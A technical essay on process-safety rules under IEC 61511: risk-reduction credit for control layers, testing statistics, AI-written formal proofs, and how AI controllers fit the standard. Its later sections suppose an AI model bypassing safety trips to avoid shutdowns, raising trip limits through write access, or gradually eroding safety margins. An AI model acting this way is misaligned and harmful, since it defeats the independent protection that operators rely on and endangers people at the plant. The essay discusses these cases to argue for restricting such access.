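Sharing a processor does more harm when the BPCS starts the event. If processor faults account for 5% of the level loop's dangerous failures, and the pump-stopping function runs on the same processor, that function misses all of those failures and one in ten of the others, so it reduces risk by a factor of about 7 instead of 10. With a SIL 1 function at a PFD of 0.01, the vessel would overfill almost one and a half times as often as the company tolerates.

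Marszal's rule of thumb allows a shared processor as long as the sensors, cards and output devices are separate. The official guidance is stricter. In its example, a flow control loop starts the event, and the protection layer is a pressure vent with its own transmitter, valve and independent BPCS logic solver. The guidance also calls for a quantitative analysis of common causes before a company claims two control layers, or claims one when the BPCS started the event.

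The guidance's argument is stronger when the BPCS starts the event. A fault tree needs a failure rate for the shared processor, but data exist only for the hardware. A programming error, or an engineer loading the wrong file into the controller, can cause the overfill and also disable the layer that protects against it. A second controller reduces this risk but doesn't remove it if the same engineer programs both.

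If BPCS failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour and a BPCS layer stops nine in ten of the resulting events, the rate of hazardous events is 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a single function in continuous operation, that rate is at the most demanding end of the SIL 1 range. The rules therefore let two parts of an ordinary control system jointly claim better performance than either could claim alone, but the claim is valid only if the two parts are independent.

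The standard treats safety systems in much the same way. Kenexis explains that three SIL 1 functions in one SIS do not add up to SIL 3, because they share a logic solver that may be good enough only for SIL 1. Under clause 9.2.8, a company that divides a risk reduction between several functions in one SIS must show that the whole system achieves the total reduction.

### When instruments must supply more than 10,000

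Even if every layer stays within its own limit, the total credit for instruments can be implausibly large. Clauses 9.2.5 to 9.2.7 apply when an SIS, several SISs, or an SIS together with a BPCS layer must supply a risk reduction factor of more than 10,000.

The 2003 edition had special conditions only for single functions at SIL 4. Primatech reports that the second edition removed them, probably because of a general view that process plants should not use SIL 4. The second edition did remove those conditions, but its new clauses are broader, so a company can't avoid them by dividing one SIL 4 function into a SIL 3 function and a control layer.

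A common combination is one control layer at 10, one alarm at 10 and a SIF at 100. The total is exactly 10,000, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. If the SIF has to supply 200, the total is 20,000 and the clauses apply. Kenexis treats 10,000 itself as the trigger in its article on the 2016 edition. This is a sensible precaution, since the inputs are rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

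Clause 9.2.5 first requires the company to reconsider the application. The company must consider whether it can make the process safer, add protection that does not use instruments, make the accident less severe (for example, by holding a smaller amount of hazardous material), or make the initiating event less frequent.

If the required risk reduction factor is still above 10,000, clause 9.2.6 directs the company towards several layers with lower individual requirements. The company's review of common causes must cover the other layers, whatever creates the demand, and the dependencies created when the same people operate, maintain and test everything. Clause 9.2.7 requires the company to quantify these dependencies before it goes ahead.

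In Kenexis's example, only instruments protect a hydrocracker against a runaway reaction and the release that could follow. The BPCS can quench the reaction, and the SIS can isolate the reactor and release its pressure. Kenexis estimates that initiating events occur at least 0.1 times a year.

Suppose the company tolerates such a release once in 200,000 years, or 0.000005 times a year. The instruments must then provide a risk reduction factor of 0.1 / 0.000005 = 20,000. With a credit of 10 for the quench, the SIS must provide a factor of 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 range. Each layer is within its limit, and the design would pass an ordinary LOPA.

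The quantitative assessment might show that the risk is still too high. If one cause disabled both the quench and the SIS on one demand in 10,000, it alone would lead to 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 releases a year, twice the tolerable number. A better transmitter or valve in either layer would not reduce that figure. Adding a layer without instruments, credited with a factor of 10, would lower the risk reduction required from the instrumented layers to a factor of 2,000, below the threshold. The SIS would then have to supply only a factor of 200, which is in the SIL 2 range.

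Kenexis has an interest in recommending these assessments because it sells them, under the name focused quantitative risk analysis. Marszal also acknowledges a suspicion that detailed analysis is a way of writing down numbers until an inconvenient SIL target disappears. This is a real risk because the result depends heavily on the common cause figures, which are the least certain inputs. A company gets more from the assessment by using it to find and remove shared causes than by using it to defend a design it has already chosen.

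## Why the limit is ten, and what it takes to claim more

The factor of ten comes from the SIL table. SIL 1 starts just above a risk reduction factor of 10, so claiming more than that for a control system means claiming SIL 1 performance.

### The edge of SIL 1

Suppose the company in the overfill example claims a factor of 50 for the control layer that stops the feed pump. A SIF with that factor would be a SIL 1 function, and the company would have to specify, test and manage it under IEC 61511. Without the limit, the company could claim the same credit for ordinary control software without doing that work. Few companies would then build SIL 1 functions.

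The limit on the failure rate of a BPCS that starts an accident has the same basis. In guidance issued with the first edition, the IEC (2003) explains that a claim below 10⁻⁵ per hour would fall inside the SIL table, and that the limit keeps people from placing high confidence in systems that don't meet the standard.

Under the 2003 guidance, the same limit applies to an alarm that relies on an operator's response. A company can claim a factor of up to 10 for the alarm and response without designing them to IEC 61511. To claim more, it has to design the whole chain to the standard: the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to stop the process.

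The number ten is partly a convention. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, and the lowest level had to start at some value. If SIL 1 had started at 5 or 20, the limit would be 5 or 20 by the same argument.

### What the hardware formula leaves out

A calculation from hardware failure rates alone would give a different limit. Take a control layer that develops hidden dangerous faults at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 0.0876 a year, which is the lowest rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary BPCS that starts an accident. If technicians test the layer once a year:

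PFD ≈ λT/2 = 0.0876 × 1 / 2 ≈ 0.044

That is a risk reduction factor of about 23. Monthly tests would give a PFD of 0.0037 and a factor of about 270, in the SIL 2 range. By this formula, a company could claim almost any credit by testing more often.

But tests only help with faults that they can find. If an engineer specified the wrong trip limit, a technician who tests the function against that specification will pass it every time. Suppose errors of this kind make the layer fail on 5% of demands, whatever the state of the hardware:

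yearly tests: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.044 ≈ 0.092, a factor of 11

monthly tests: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0037 ≈ 0.054, a factor of 19

Testing twelve times as often now less than doubles the factor. The 5% is an illustration, and nobody can calculate the real figure. According to a note to the SIL table in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.1 allows for systematic failures on about 6% of demands.

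The standard limits safety systems for the same reason. No single SIF may claim a PFD below 10⁻⁵, even if its hardware calculation gives one, because the IEC presumes that systematic and common mode failures will prevent such performance. Its guidance gives the example of an SIS with a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Two of them would have a calculated factor of about 10 million, but they would share a technology, a specification and a maintenance crew. The IEC prefers adding a simple relay system with a factor of about 130, made of parts as different as possible, and expects even this pair to fall somewhat short of the calculated 430,000.

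### The HSE study of 34 incidents

Accident records give some idea of where systematic errors come from. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), first published in 1995, is a booklet on control system failures. It describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). HSE sorted all 34 by the stage at which the primary cause arose.

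| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

In 22 of the 34 incidents, the primary cause was present before normal operation began. The table groups causes by stage, so it does not separate worn-out hardware from human error, but most of it concerns mistakes that a hardware failure rate does not cover.

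O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example of a specification error. A plant used its ordinary water supply for firefighting, with a low-pressure alarm to warn staff when they needed an alternative. When somebody closed off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. It could detect low pressure, as specified, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available. A technician who tested the alarm by lowering the pressure at the sensor would have found nothing wrong.

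The HSE study is weak evidence for any particular number. HSE counted incidents but not the control systems that worked, so the study cannot give a failure rate. Its purpose was to show that companies could have prevented obvious defects, which favours cases with a clear mistake. The detailed cases include crushing, an amputation, a microwave injury and a faulty radiation shield, as well as gas releases and an acid spill, so many are unlike anything in a refinery. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share of incidents caused by specification errors could be from about 30% to 60%.

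The analysis is also old, though HSE left it unchanged in the 2003 edition and judged that its findings still applied despite substantial advances in control technology. That is plausible, because better processors do not improve the specifications. The study supports the view that calculations of hardware failure omit a large part of the problem, but it cannot show whether the right limit is 5, 10 or 30.

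### What failure-free tests can show

A company could try to demonstrate a better figure by testing the function as a whole, including its software. If the function fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a PFD of p or better with 95% confidence, the company needs enough failure-free tests to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

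For p = 0.1, this gives 29 tests. If one test fails, the company needs more of them to support the same claim.

| PFD claimed | Risk reduction factor | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For a control loop that runs all the time, the company counts failure-free hours instead of demands. The chance of no failure in t hours at a constant rate λ is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the company needs about 300,000 failure-free hours. That is 34 years for one loop, or about three and a half years for ten identical loops in similar service.

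Given these numbers, ten seems a sensible limit. A company can run 29 tests in a few weeks, so it can check a claim of 10 without a large programme, but a claim of 100 takes ten times as many tests.

The hard part is making the tests realistic. The overfill vessel has a demand about once in ten years, so 29 real demands would take about 290 years, and the company has to simulate them. Repeating one simulated high level 299 times would not be enough, because a program usually gives the same answer to the same inputs. The tests have to vary as real demands do, with fast and slow filling, start-ups, different liquids, and operators who have left a control loop in manual. The designers may still fail to test situations they overlooked when they wrote the specification.

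*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that correcting a fault found in testing may introduce a worse one. Strictly, the company should start counting again from zero after any such correction.

### Very high reliability and the use of prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini wrote mainly about software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls with a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They showed how slowly testing builds confidence. As engineers removed faults from one command and control system, the total running time on test rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Testers first find the faults that show up often, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

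They also worked out what an observer who starts with no opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give the system an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, the observer would have to believe almost from the start that it would last that long.

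Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average.

Neither paper rules out crediting a control system with more than a factor of ten. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate "ultrareliable" below 10⁻⁷ per hour and "moderate" between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. The whole SIL 1 range, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, is moderate. They also calculate that testing could demonstrate ultrareliability for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. A high-level trip is somewhat like this, although simulating a filling vessel takes longer than the tenth of a second they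 assumed per test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴. The level anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the simulator and the program that checks each answer.

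They also suggested a better way to use evidence from before the tests. Good development practice aims to leave no faults at all, so it supports a belief that the software is perfect, rather than a belief in any particular PFD. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before testing, that a function has no relevant fault. Otherwise it fails on some unknown share q of demands. After 29 failure-free tests:

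average PFD = 0.5 × q × (1 − q)²⁹ / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)²⁹)

A large q would almost certainly have caused a failure in the tests, and a small q adds little to the average PFD. The worst value in between gives an average PFD of about 0.0094, a risk reduction factor of over 100. So the 29 tests that support a factor of 10 on their own could support a factor of 100 with good prior evidence. If the initial chance of perfection is only 10%, the worst-case average PFD is about 0.037, a factor of 27.

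The 50% is hard to justify. A developer's record helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n projects. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, if the next project resembles the others and somebody checked that the ten really succeeded. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a system's dependability.

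### Two routes above ten

IEC 61511 doesn't require a calculation of this kind. To claim a factor of more than ten, a company must use suitable equipment and carry out the duties in the standard for as long as the function is in service. The equipment can qualify through development under IEC 61508 or through documented prior use.

IEC 61508 requires the manufacturer to control systematic errors in both hardware and software during development. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires compliance with IEC 61508 at SIL 4, for programmable logic solvers at SIL 3, and for any logic solver programmed in a general-purpose language.

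Prior use, under clause 11.5.3, depends on experience with the device. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires evidence on four points:

- the manufacturer's quality and configuration management
- the exact identity of the device
- its performance in similar duties and surroundings
- the amount of operating experience

Many plants already keep a list of approved sensors and valves and remove the ones that perform badly. The IEC guidance accepts such lists as a starting point if they record the version of each device and both the plant and the manufacturer track failures. The manufacturer also has to assess the effect of every modification. Ten years of good service with one version of a transmitter's firmware may be little evidence that the next version is reliable, because an update can introduce a new fault.

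Experience with a valve carries over to a new job more easily than experience with a logic solver, because a valve does much the same thing in a control loop as in a trip. Whether experience with a logic solver is relevant depends on the hardware and software versions, the application program, the arrangement of inputs and outputs, and how often demands occur. According to the guidance, years of running simple ladder logic on a PLC may be irrelevant if the new task involves complex calculations.

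The 2003 text also requires a formal assessment of a logic solver used in a SIL 2 function. Assessors must confirm, among other things, that engineers have tested the device by inserting faults, that it monitors the order in which its program runs, and that it uses no artificial intelligence.

Whichever route the company uses for the equipment, it must still manage the function to the standard. For the pump-stopping function, this starts with writing down the level at which the pump must stop, how quickly it must stop, how often technicians will test the function, and what happens when a fault appears. These duties correspond closely to the stages in HSE's table, including specification and later changes, where most of the incidents originated.

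Claiming more than a factor of ten involves less hardware work than one might expect. At SIL 1, the 2003 edition requires no spare sensor or valve, as long as the device mostly fails to the safe state or its dangerous faults are detectable. A SIL 1 function and an ordinary control layer may therefore contain much the same parts. The SIL 1 function gets more credit because there is evidence that somebody specified those parts correctly and maintains them to that specification.

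### Do modern control systems deserve more credit?

Many engineers think the limit is too strict, and they mainly object to the assumed rate of 0.1 dangerous failures a year for a control loop. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal suggests this rate may be closer to a 99% confidence limit on hardware failures than to a typical value. Modern controllers also detect many of their own faults, and a flat limit gives a well-run plant no more credit than a poorly run one.

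The effect on the overfill vessel is smaller than the complaint suggests. Suppose its level loop fails dangerously once in 50 years, so that the assumed rate is five times too high. The layers must then provide a risk reduction factor of 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200. With a credit of 10 for the second control layer, the SIF must provide a factor of 20, which is still in the SIL 1 range. The company still needed a SIF, but a PFD of 0.05 would have been enough instead of the 0.01 it bought. It could replace the SIF with an ordinary layer only if the loop failed dangerously no more than once in 100 years.

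The evidence behind the complaint also covers only half of the limit. Control loops run all the time and a faulty one soon causes trouble, so engineers know that theirs rarely fail. That experience helps them estimate how often a loop will start an accident, but they can learn little from it about a control layer that waits years for a demand, because nobody notices its faults until a test or an emergency. For example, an engineer with 30 years of reliable level control may never have seen the pump-stopping function work.

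Plant-wide averages can also hide bad cases such as the sticking gauge at Buncefield. The limit partly protects against this kind of mistake, although no generic figure would have been high enough for that gauge.

A system that follows the practices in IEC 61508 gets a factor of 100, and one that doesn't gets 10. The exact ratio is probably arbitrary if nobody can show what the practices achieve, but they address known causes of accidents, and a company that follows them keeps records that an assessor can check. With an ordinary control system, the assessor often has only the company's opinion. The rate of 0.1 a year is probably too pessimistic for many loops, but a company with good data can justify a lower one. The limit of ten on a control layer that seldom acts has better support, and many plants would struggle to prove even a factor of ten.

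### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Testing covers only a sample of situations, while a mathematical proof can cover every input a program might receive. Until recently, proofs took experts so long that few industries used them. Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, argued in *Prediction* that AI would make them much cheaper. An AI model may write an invalid proof, but a small, separately verified program called a proof checker rejects it, and the model tries again.

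Large-scale results followed within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into precise specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so they also cover errors that a compiler might introduce.

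The work uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Testing with 299 simulated demands would probably miss such a rare combination of conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two doubts about proofs in 1993. One was that a proof may contain an error, and automatic checking has largely resolved it. The other was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones, and better proof tools don't help with that.

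For the overfill vessel, Claude might prove that the program always orders the pump to stop within one second of a level reading above the limit. That would rule out a whole class of programming errors. But the proof would still hold, and the vessel could still overfill, if an engineer had set the limit above the top of the vessel, if a change in the liquid's density made the transmitter read low, or if the motor switch had jammed. Proofs would help most with design and implementation, which HSE's table lists as the primary cause of only 5 of the 34 incidents.

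Proofs could also help with later changes, which caused seven of the incidents. Claude corrected some of the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired software. A plant could require a new proof after each change to a control program, which might catch an edit to one loop that interferes with another. Specifications could also improve, because someone has to state a requirement precisely before anyone can prove that the program meets it, which makes vague requirements easier to notice.

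According to RBC-Ukraine, the 2026 proofs so far cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a modelled Linux environment. A plant controller typically runs many tasks at once and exchanges data with other equipment. But the programs engineers write for it are often short and use restricted languages, which should make them easier to verify than an image decoder.

A proof could also strengthen the prior evidence in the earlier calculation. If it raised the chance of a fault-free function from 10% to 50%, the worst-case PFD after 29 successful tests would fall from 0.037 to 0.0094. But a fault-free function also needs a correct specification, which a proof cannot establish. Littlewood and Strigini also complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, any number for the improvement is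 a guess.

When programs are easy to prove correct, we can therefore expect more control software to meet the requirements for a higher credit. That doesn't justify raising the factor-of-ten limit for software that doesn't meet them, because a company can prove a program correct and still give it the wrong trip limit.

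## What the rules mean for an AI component that issues control actions

The rules in the 2016 text of IEC 61511 apply to AI controllers, even though nobody wrote them with AI in mind, because the standard classifies equipment by the job it does. *Basic Process Control System*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, defines the BPCS as the system that keeps the process running as desired, excluding only safety instrumented functions "with a claimed SIL ≥ 1".

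A trained model that reads flows and levels and moves a feed valve, or changes the setpoint of the loop that moves it, fits this definition. It is therefore part of the BPCS, whether it is a small neural network inside a controller or a large language model (LLM) connected to the control room. Its status depends on the risk reduction the company claims for it, not on how well it performs. If the company claims a factor of 10 or no reduction at all, the model remains ordinary control software.

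If a model runs on a separate server and only sends setpoints to the control system, counting it as part of the BPCS is still more cautious and fits the purpose of the rule better. On a literal reading, the model could be outside the BPCS, because the definition lists "other programmable systems" among the sources of a BPCS's inputs. Clause 9.3.4 allows two BPCS layers when an event starts outside the BPCS, so an analyst could then claim a factor of 100 from control software against the model's errors instead of 10. But those errors reach the process through the same controllers that would have to provide the protection.

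Such models already run real processes. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, describes a reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and error, used on processes that conventional controllers handle badly. The Japanese company ENEOS Materials uses another at a chemical plant.

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that an AI's authority creates the risk, rather than its capability. Koelemij would ask what a model can change, under which conditions, and how directly its outputs reach the process. These are also the right questions for applying IEC 61511. A model can cause demands, protect against them, or alter the safety system, and different rules cover each role. One product may have all three roles, so the analyst has to check each of its permissions separately.

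### When the model causes demands

Under clause 8.2.2, an analyst may not assume that BPCS failures start a dangerous event less often than about 0.1 times a year. Kenexis points out that companies write 0.1 into their procedures as a generic value for every control loop, whatever its design or duty. The true rate may be higher for an AI controller, because it is subject to failures of the same transmitters and valves as a conventional loop and adds errors of its own.

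In the overfill example, suppose the hardware still fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the model drives the level dangerously high another 0.4 times a year, perhaps when the feed differs from anything in its training data. There are now 0.5 demands a year, and the layers must together provide a factor of

0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000

The second control layer still gets credit for a risk reduction factor of 10, so the SIF must provide a factor of 500. It therefore needs a PFD of 0.002, which moves it from SIL 1 to SIL 2. If the company keeps the old SIF with its PFD of 0.01, the vessel overfills 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, five times the tolerable frequency.

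The upgrade is expensive. If the shutdown valve again gets half of the allowed PFD, the company must either test it every five weeks instead of twice a year or install a second valve.

| Demands per year | Factor the SIF needs if the control layer gets credit for 10 | Factor the SIF needs if the control layer gets no credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 (SIL 1) | 1,000 (SIL 2) |
| 0.2 | 200 (SIL 2) | 2,000 (SIL 3) |
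| 0.5 | 500 (SIL 2) | 5,000 (SIL 3) |
| 1 | 1,000 (SIL 2) | 10,000 (SIL 3) |

The last column applies if, for example, the pump-stopping function runs on the AI controller's own platform. If there were more than one demand a year, the instruments would have to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000, and the company would have to reconsider the process design under clause 9.2.5.

The company may not discover the true demand rate for years. At 0.5 demands a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−0.5t), which takes six years to fall to 5%. The company may have retrained the model many times by then, so data from the early years would be weak evidence about the current version. High-level alarms are more frequent than trips, so counting them before and after the model goes into service would give an earlier warning.

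An AI controller could also make demands rarer, for instance by handling disturbances that used to upset the level. But the company would have to prove a rate below the minimum before using that rate. Under the rule, a model's extra failures therefore count in full, but its improvements get no automatic credit. This seems reasonable for a new kind of controller, because underestimating the demand rate could lead to an overfill, while overestimating it would lead to a SIF that is better than necessary.

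### When the model is the protection

Imubit, which sells AI optimisation to process plants, writes that its approach creates "a protective layer against human error". This may be a fair description of how the product helps operators, but in a layer of protection analysis, clause 9.3.2 would allow it a risk reduction factor of at most 10.

Even credit for a factor of 10 requires more than good performance. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal says a credited layer must also be specific to the hazard, independent, auditable and testable, and the company must secure it against tampering and control changes to it. A model that adjusts thousands of variables to keep a plant within limits is hard to describe as specific to an overfill. A model whose only job is to stop the feed pump when the vessel is about to overflow is a much better candidate. If an operator starts the filling by opening the wrong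 valve, such a model could get credit for a factor of 10, as long as it has its own sensor and the company tests it.

It gets nothing for an event that it started. Suppose the model that causes 0.4 of the 0.5 demands a year is also supposed to stop the pump. It misses all of its own errors and one in ten of the other events:

average PFD = (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82

The model reduces the frequency of overfills by a factor of only 1.2. Sharing a sensor similarly limits the reduction in events caused by that sensor's failure, as happened with the stuck level transmitter.

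Unlike a simple high-level switch, a model that reads the flows into and out of the vessel can detect that the vessel is filling even though the level reading hasn't moved. If it runs separately from the level controller, it could justify a factor of 10 against a stuck transmitter, because it doesn't need a correct level reading. It would then be the one BPCS layer that clause 9.3.4 allows when the BPCS starts the event, so the analyst could not also credit the pump-stopping function.

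A second copy of the controlling model is no better than a hot backup controller, because it gives the same wrong output for the same input. Two different models are harder to judge, because they may share training data or a base model. Both belong with the shared items that analysts check for under the note to clause 9.3.5. If the plant's records contain no example of a particular disturbance, two models trained on those records may both respond badly to it.

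Alarms can also lose their credit. Some companies use AI to sort alarms so that operators see the urgent ones first. If the same model raises the level in a tank and then ranks the high-level alarm as unimportant, the operator may never respond, and the alarm is not an independent layer for that event.

### When the model can change the safety system

A model with write access to the SIS could raise a trip limit, switch on a bypass or edit the safety program. Kenexis calls the maintenance and engineering interface the most powerful, and potentially the most dangerous, point of access to a safety controller. An AI agent working under an engineer's login on a shared workstation may have this access even if nobody intended the agent to use it.

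Under clause 11.2.2, this access makes the model part of the SIS. If the model doesn't meet the requirements for SIS equipment, the company has to remove the access to maintain the separation that clause 11.2.4 requires.

An AI component can't realistically meet the requirements at present. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition of the general standard does not permit AI. One reason is that an engineer normally writes down what a safety program must do, whereas training data specify a model's behaviour only indirectly. Reviewers also can't check a trained model by reading it, as they would a page of ladder logic.

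Removing the access matters because a model's errors may not be independent of each other. Suppose the company has upgraded the SIF to SIL 2, but on one in 100 of the model's own 0.4 demands a year, the model has also bypassed the SIF. The second control layer still stops nine in ten of these events:

0.4 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0004 overfills per year

This alone is four times the company's target. A model that pushes the process towards its trip point and bypasses the trip to avoid a shutdown could easily do worse than one in 100.

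Koelemij would forbid AI and optimisation systems from changing trip settings, modifying shutdown logic, suppressing safety functions or bypassing safeguards. A connection that only lets data out of the SIS prevents most of these actions, however the model behaves.

A model can also affect the SIS by less obvious routes. In a batch plant where the trip limit depends on the recipe, a model that selects recipes also selects trip limits, even if it has no login to the SIS. A low-flow trip may ignore the flow for 30 seconds after each pump start, so a model that keeps restarting the pump could keep the trip bypassed. The designer therefore has to trace every signal that changes the state of a SIF back to its source, and limit how often or how long an automatic bypass can apply. Kenexis recommends a time limit on every bypass and substitute protection while it lasts.

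### One model, many loops

A conventional controller usually fails one loop at a time, and layer of protection analysis reflects this by starting each scenario from a single initiating event. An AI controller may set the feed rate, the outlet flow and the temperature together. One error can then open the inlet of the overfill vessel and close its outlet, so the level rises faster than in the analysed scenario of a stuck inlet valve.

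The same model may also control many vessels. Suppose it controls 20, and a bad update causes them all to start filling at once. Each vessel may average no more demands per year than before, so 20 separate analyses would show nothing unusual. But an operator who can deal with one high-level alarm nine times out of ten cannot deal with 20 in the same few minutes. Similarly, a flare that can burn the gas from one relief valve may not have the capacity for several. The common cause assessment under clause 9.4 has to include these simultaneous events across vessels.

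### Smaller margins

Companies buy optimisers to get more out of a plant, which often means running it closer to its limits. Smaller disturbances then reach the trip point, so demands on the safety system become more frequent. There may also be less time to respond to each demand.

Suppose the overfill vessel relied on a high-level alarm and an operator instead of the pump-stopping function. The alarm sounds with 15% of the vessel's height left, and a failed loop fills the vessel at 1% a minute. The operator has 15 minutes and needs 12, so the alarm can get credit for reducing risk by a factor of 10. If the model raises the feed rate so that a failed loop fills the vessel at 1.5% a minute, the operator has 10 minutes. The alarm then loses its credit, and the SIF must reduce risk by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, even if demands stay at the old rate of 0.1 a year.

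Human operators push throughput up too, and a sudden large increase would probably prompt somebody to review the hazard analysis. Koelemij worries about gradual change, in which a compromised or badly directed model makes many small adjustments that each look plausible but together use up the safety margin.

Fixed limits on the model's outputs are a simple defence. A few lines of ordinary control code can reject any feed rate or setpoint outside the range that the hazard analysis assumed. This code is still part of the BPCS, so its credit for risk reduction is at most a factor of 10, and there is no credit if the model can edit the code.

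### Drift and retraining

A conventional level controller behaves the same way unless somebody changes it, but a model may become less accurate as the plant changes, even if its program stays the same. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) distinguish two forms of this in *AI and Functional safety*, a set of presentations for a professional society. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, for example when the vessel starts to receive a denser liquid. In concept drift, the right response to the same inputs changes, for example because a worn valve now passes more liquid at the same opening.

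Retraining can correct the drift, but it in effect produces a new controller. Myklebust and colleagues list the extra work an AI component inside a SIF would need: preparing data, training, monitoring inputs and outputs, and deciding when to retrain. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases.

The gap is wider for ordinary control because, as Kenexis notes, companies generally change control loops without a formal procedure. Retraining a model every month makes this weakness worse.

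A company that retrains a protective model also has to gather new evidence for any credit it claims. If it retrains monthly and each version needs its own 29 failure-free tests to support a factor of 10, it has to run 348 tests a year. It would do better to freeze a model that it relies on for protection and retrain only the one that optimises production.

### AI tools that write both control and safety logic

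AI can also affect a plant without controlling anything, if engineers use it to write the programs. In a small example from Lundteigen's chapter, the AI assistant Copilot helped expand the requirement that software must trip a reactor on high pressure into a design that specifies the transmitter's input card and channel and the output for the shutdown valve.

Other uses of AI come earlier in the design. Myklebust and colleagues suggest AI assistants that draw on past hazard analyses, find conflicting assumptions and convert safety specifications into machine-readable data. Leonida (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Safety* that Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex controllers, has a patent for using reinforcement learning to assess process hazards and generate protective mechanisms.

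An AI coding tool that writes both the control program and the safety program can make the same mistake in both, though it may well also catch mistakes that tired engineers miss. Suppose a tool writes the level controller and the high-level trip for a vessel that overflows at 4.8 metres. Each has its own transmitter with a range of 0 to 5 metres, but the tool scales both programs for a range of 0 to 4 metres. Every calculated level is then 20% too low. The controller, with a setpoint of 3 metres, holds the liquid at 3.75 metres, so a smaller disturbance can overfill the vessel. The trip limit is 4 metres, but when the vessel overflows the trip program calculates only 3.84 metres and does nothing, even if the two systems have separate transmitters, processors and valves.

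Even if such errors are rare, they can push the overfill rate above the target. If one in 100 of the level loop's 0.1 dangerous failures a year comes from a mistake that the tool has repeated in both the second control layer and the SIF, the vessel overfills 0.001 times a year, ten times the target. Nobody knows the real fraction. Ron and colleagues found shared failures in programs by different AI agents, so a company can't assume that a second AI tool will avoid the first one's mistakes.

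The standards offer some protection. Lundteigen reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends certified tools at every SIL, so a company has to explain any decision not to use them. Some programming software for safety controllers also will not load a program that breaks certain rules. Such checks would not catch the wrong transmitter range, because the program is valid. An engineer can better guard against this error by writing or checking the trip using the safety specification and the transmitter's data sheet, without copying anything from the control program. Plant staff can then compare the calculated level with the liquid's actual height before start-up.

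### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI in systems that monitor or control physical processes, which the agencies call operational technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. The other agencies come from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

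The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and language models can produce false but plausible information. This reason becomes weaker as models improve. The argument from process safety holds up better because it also applies to a very good model. Any controller can be wrong, so something independent has to protect the plant when it is.

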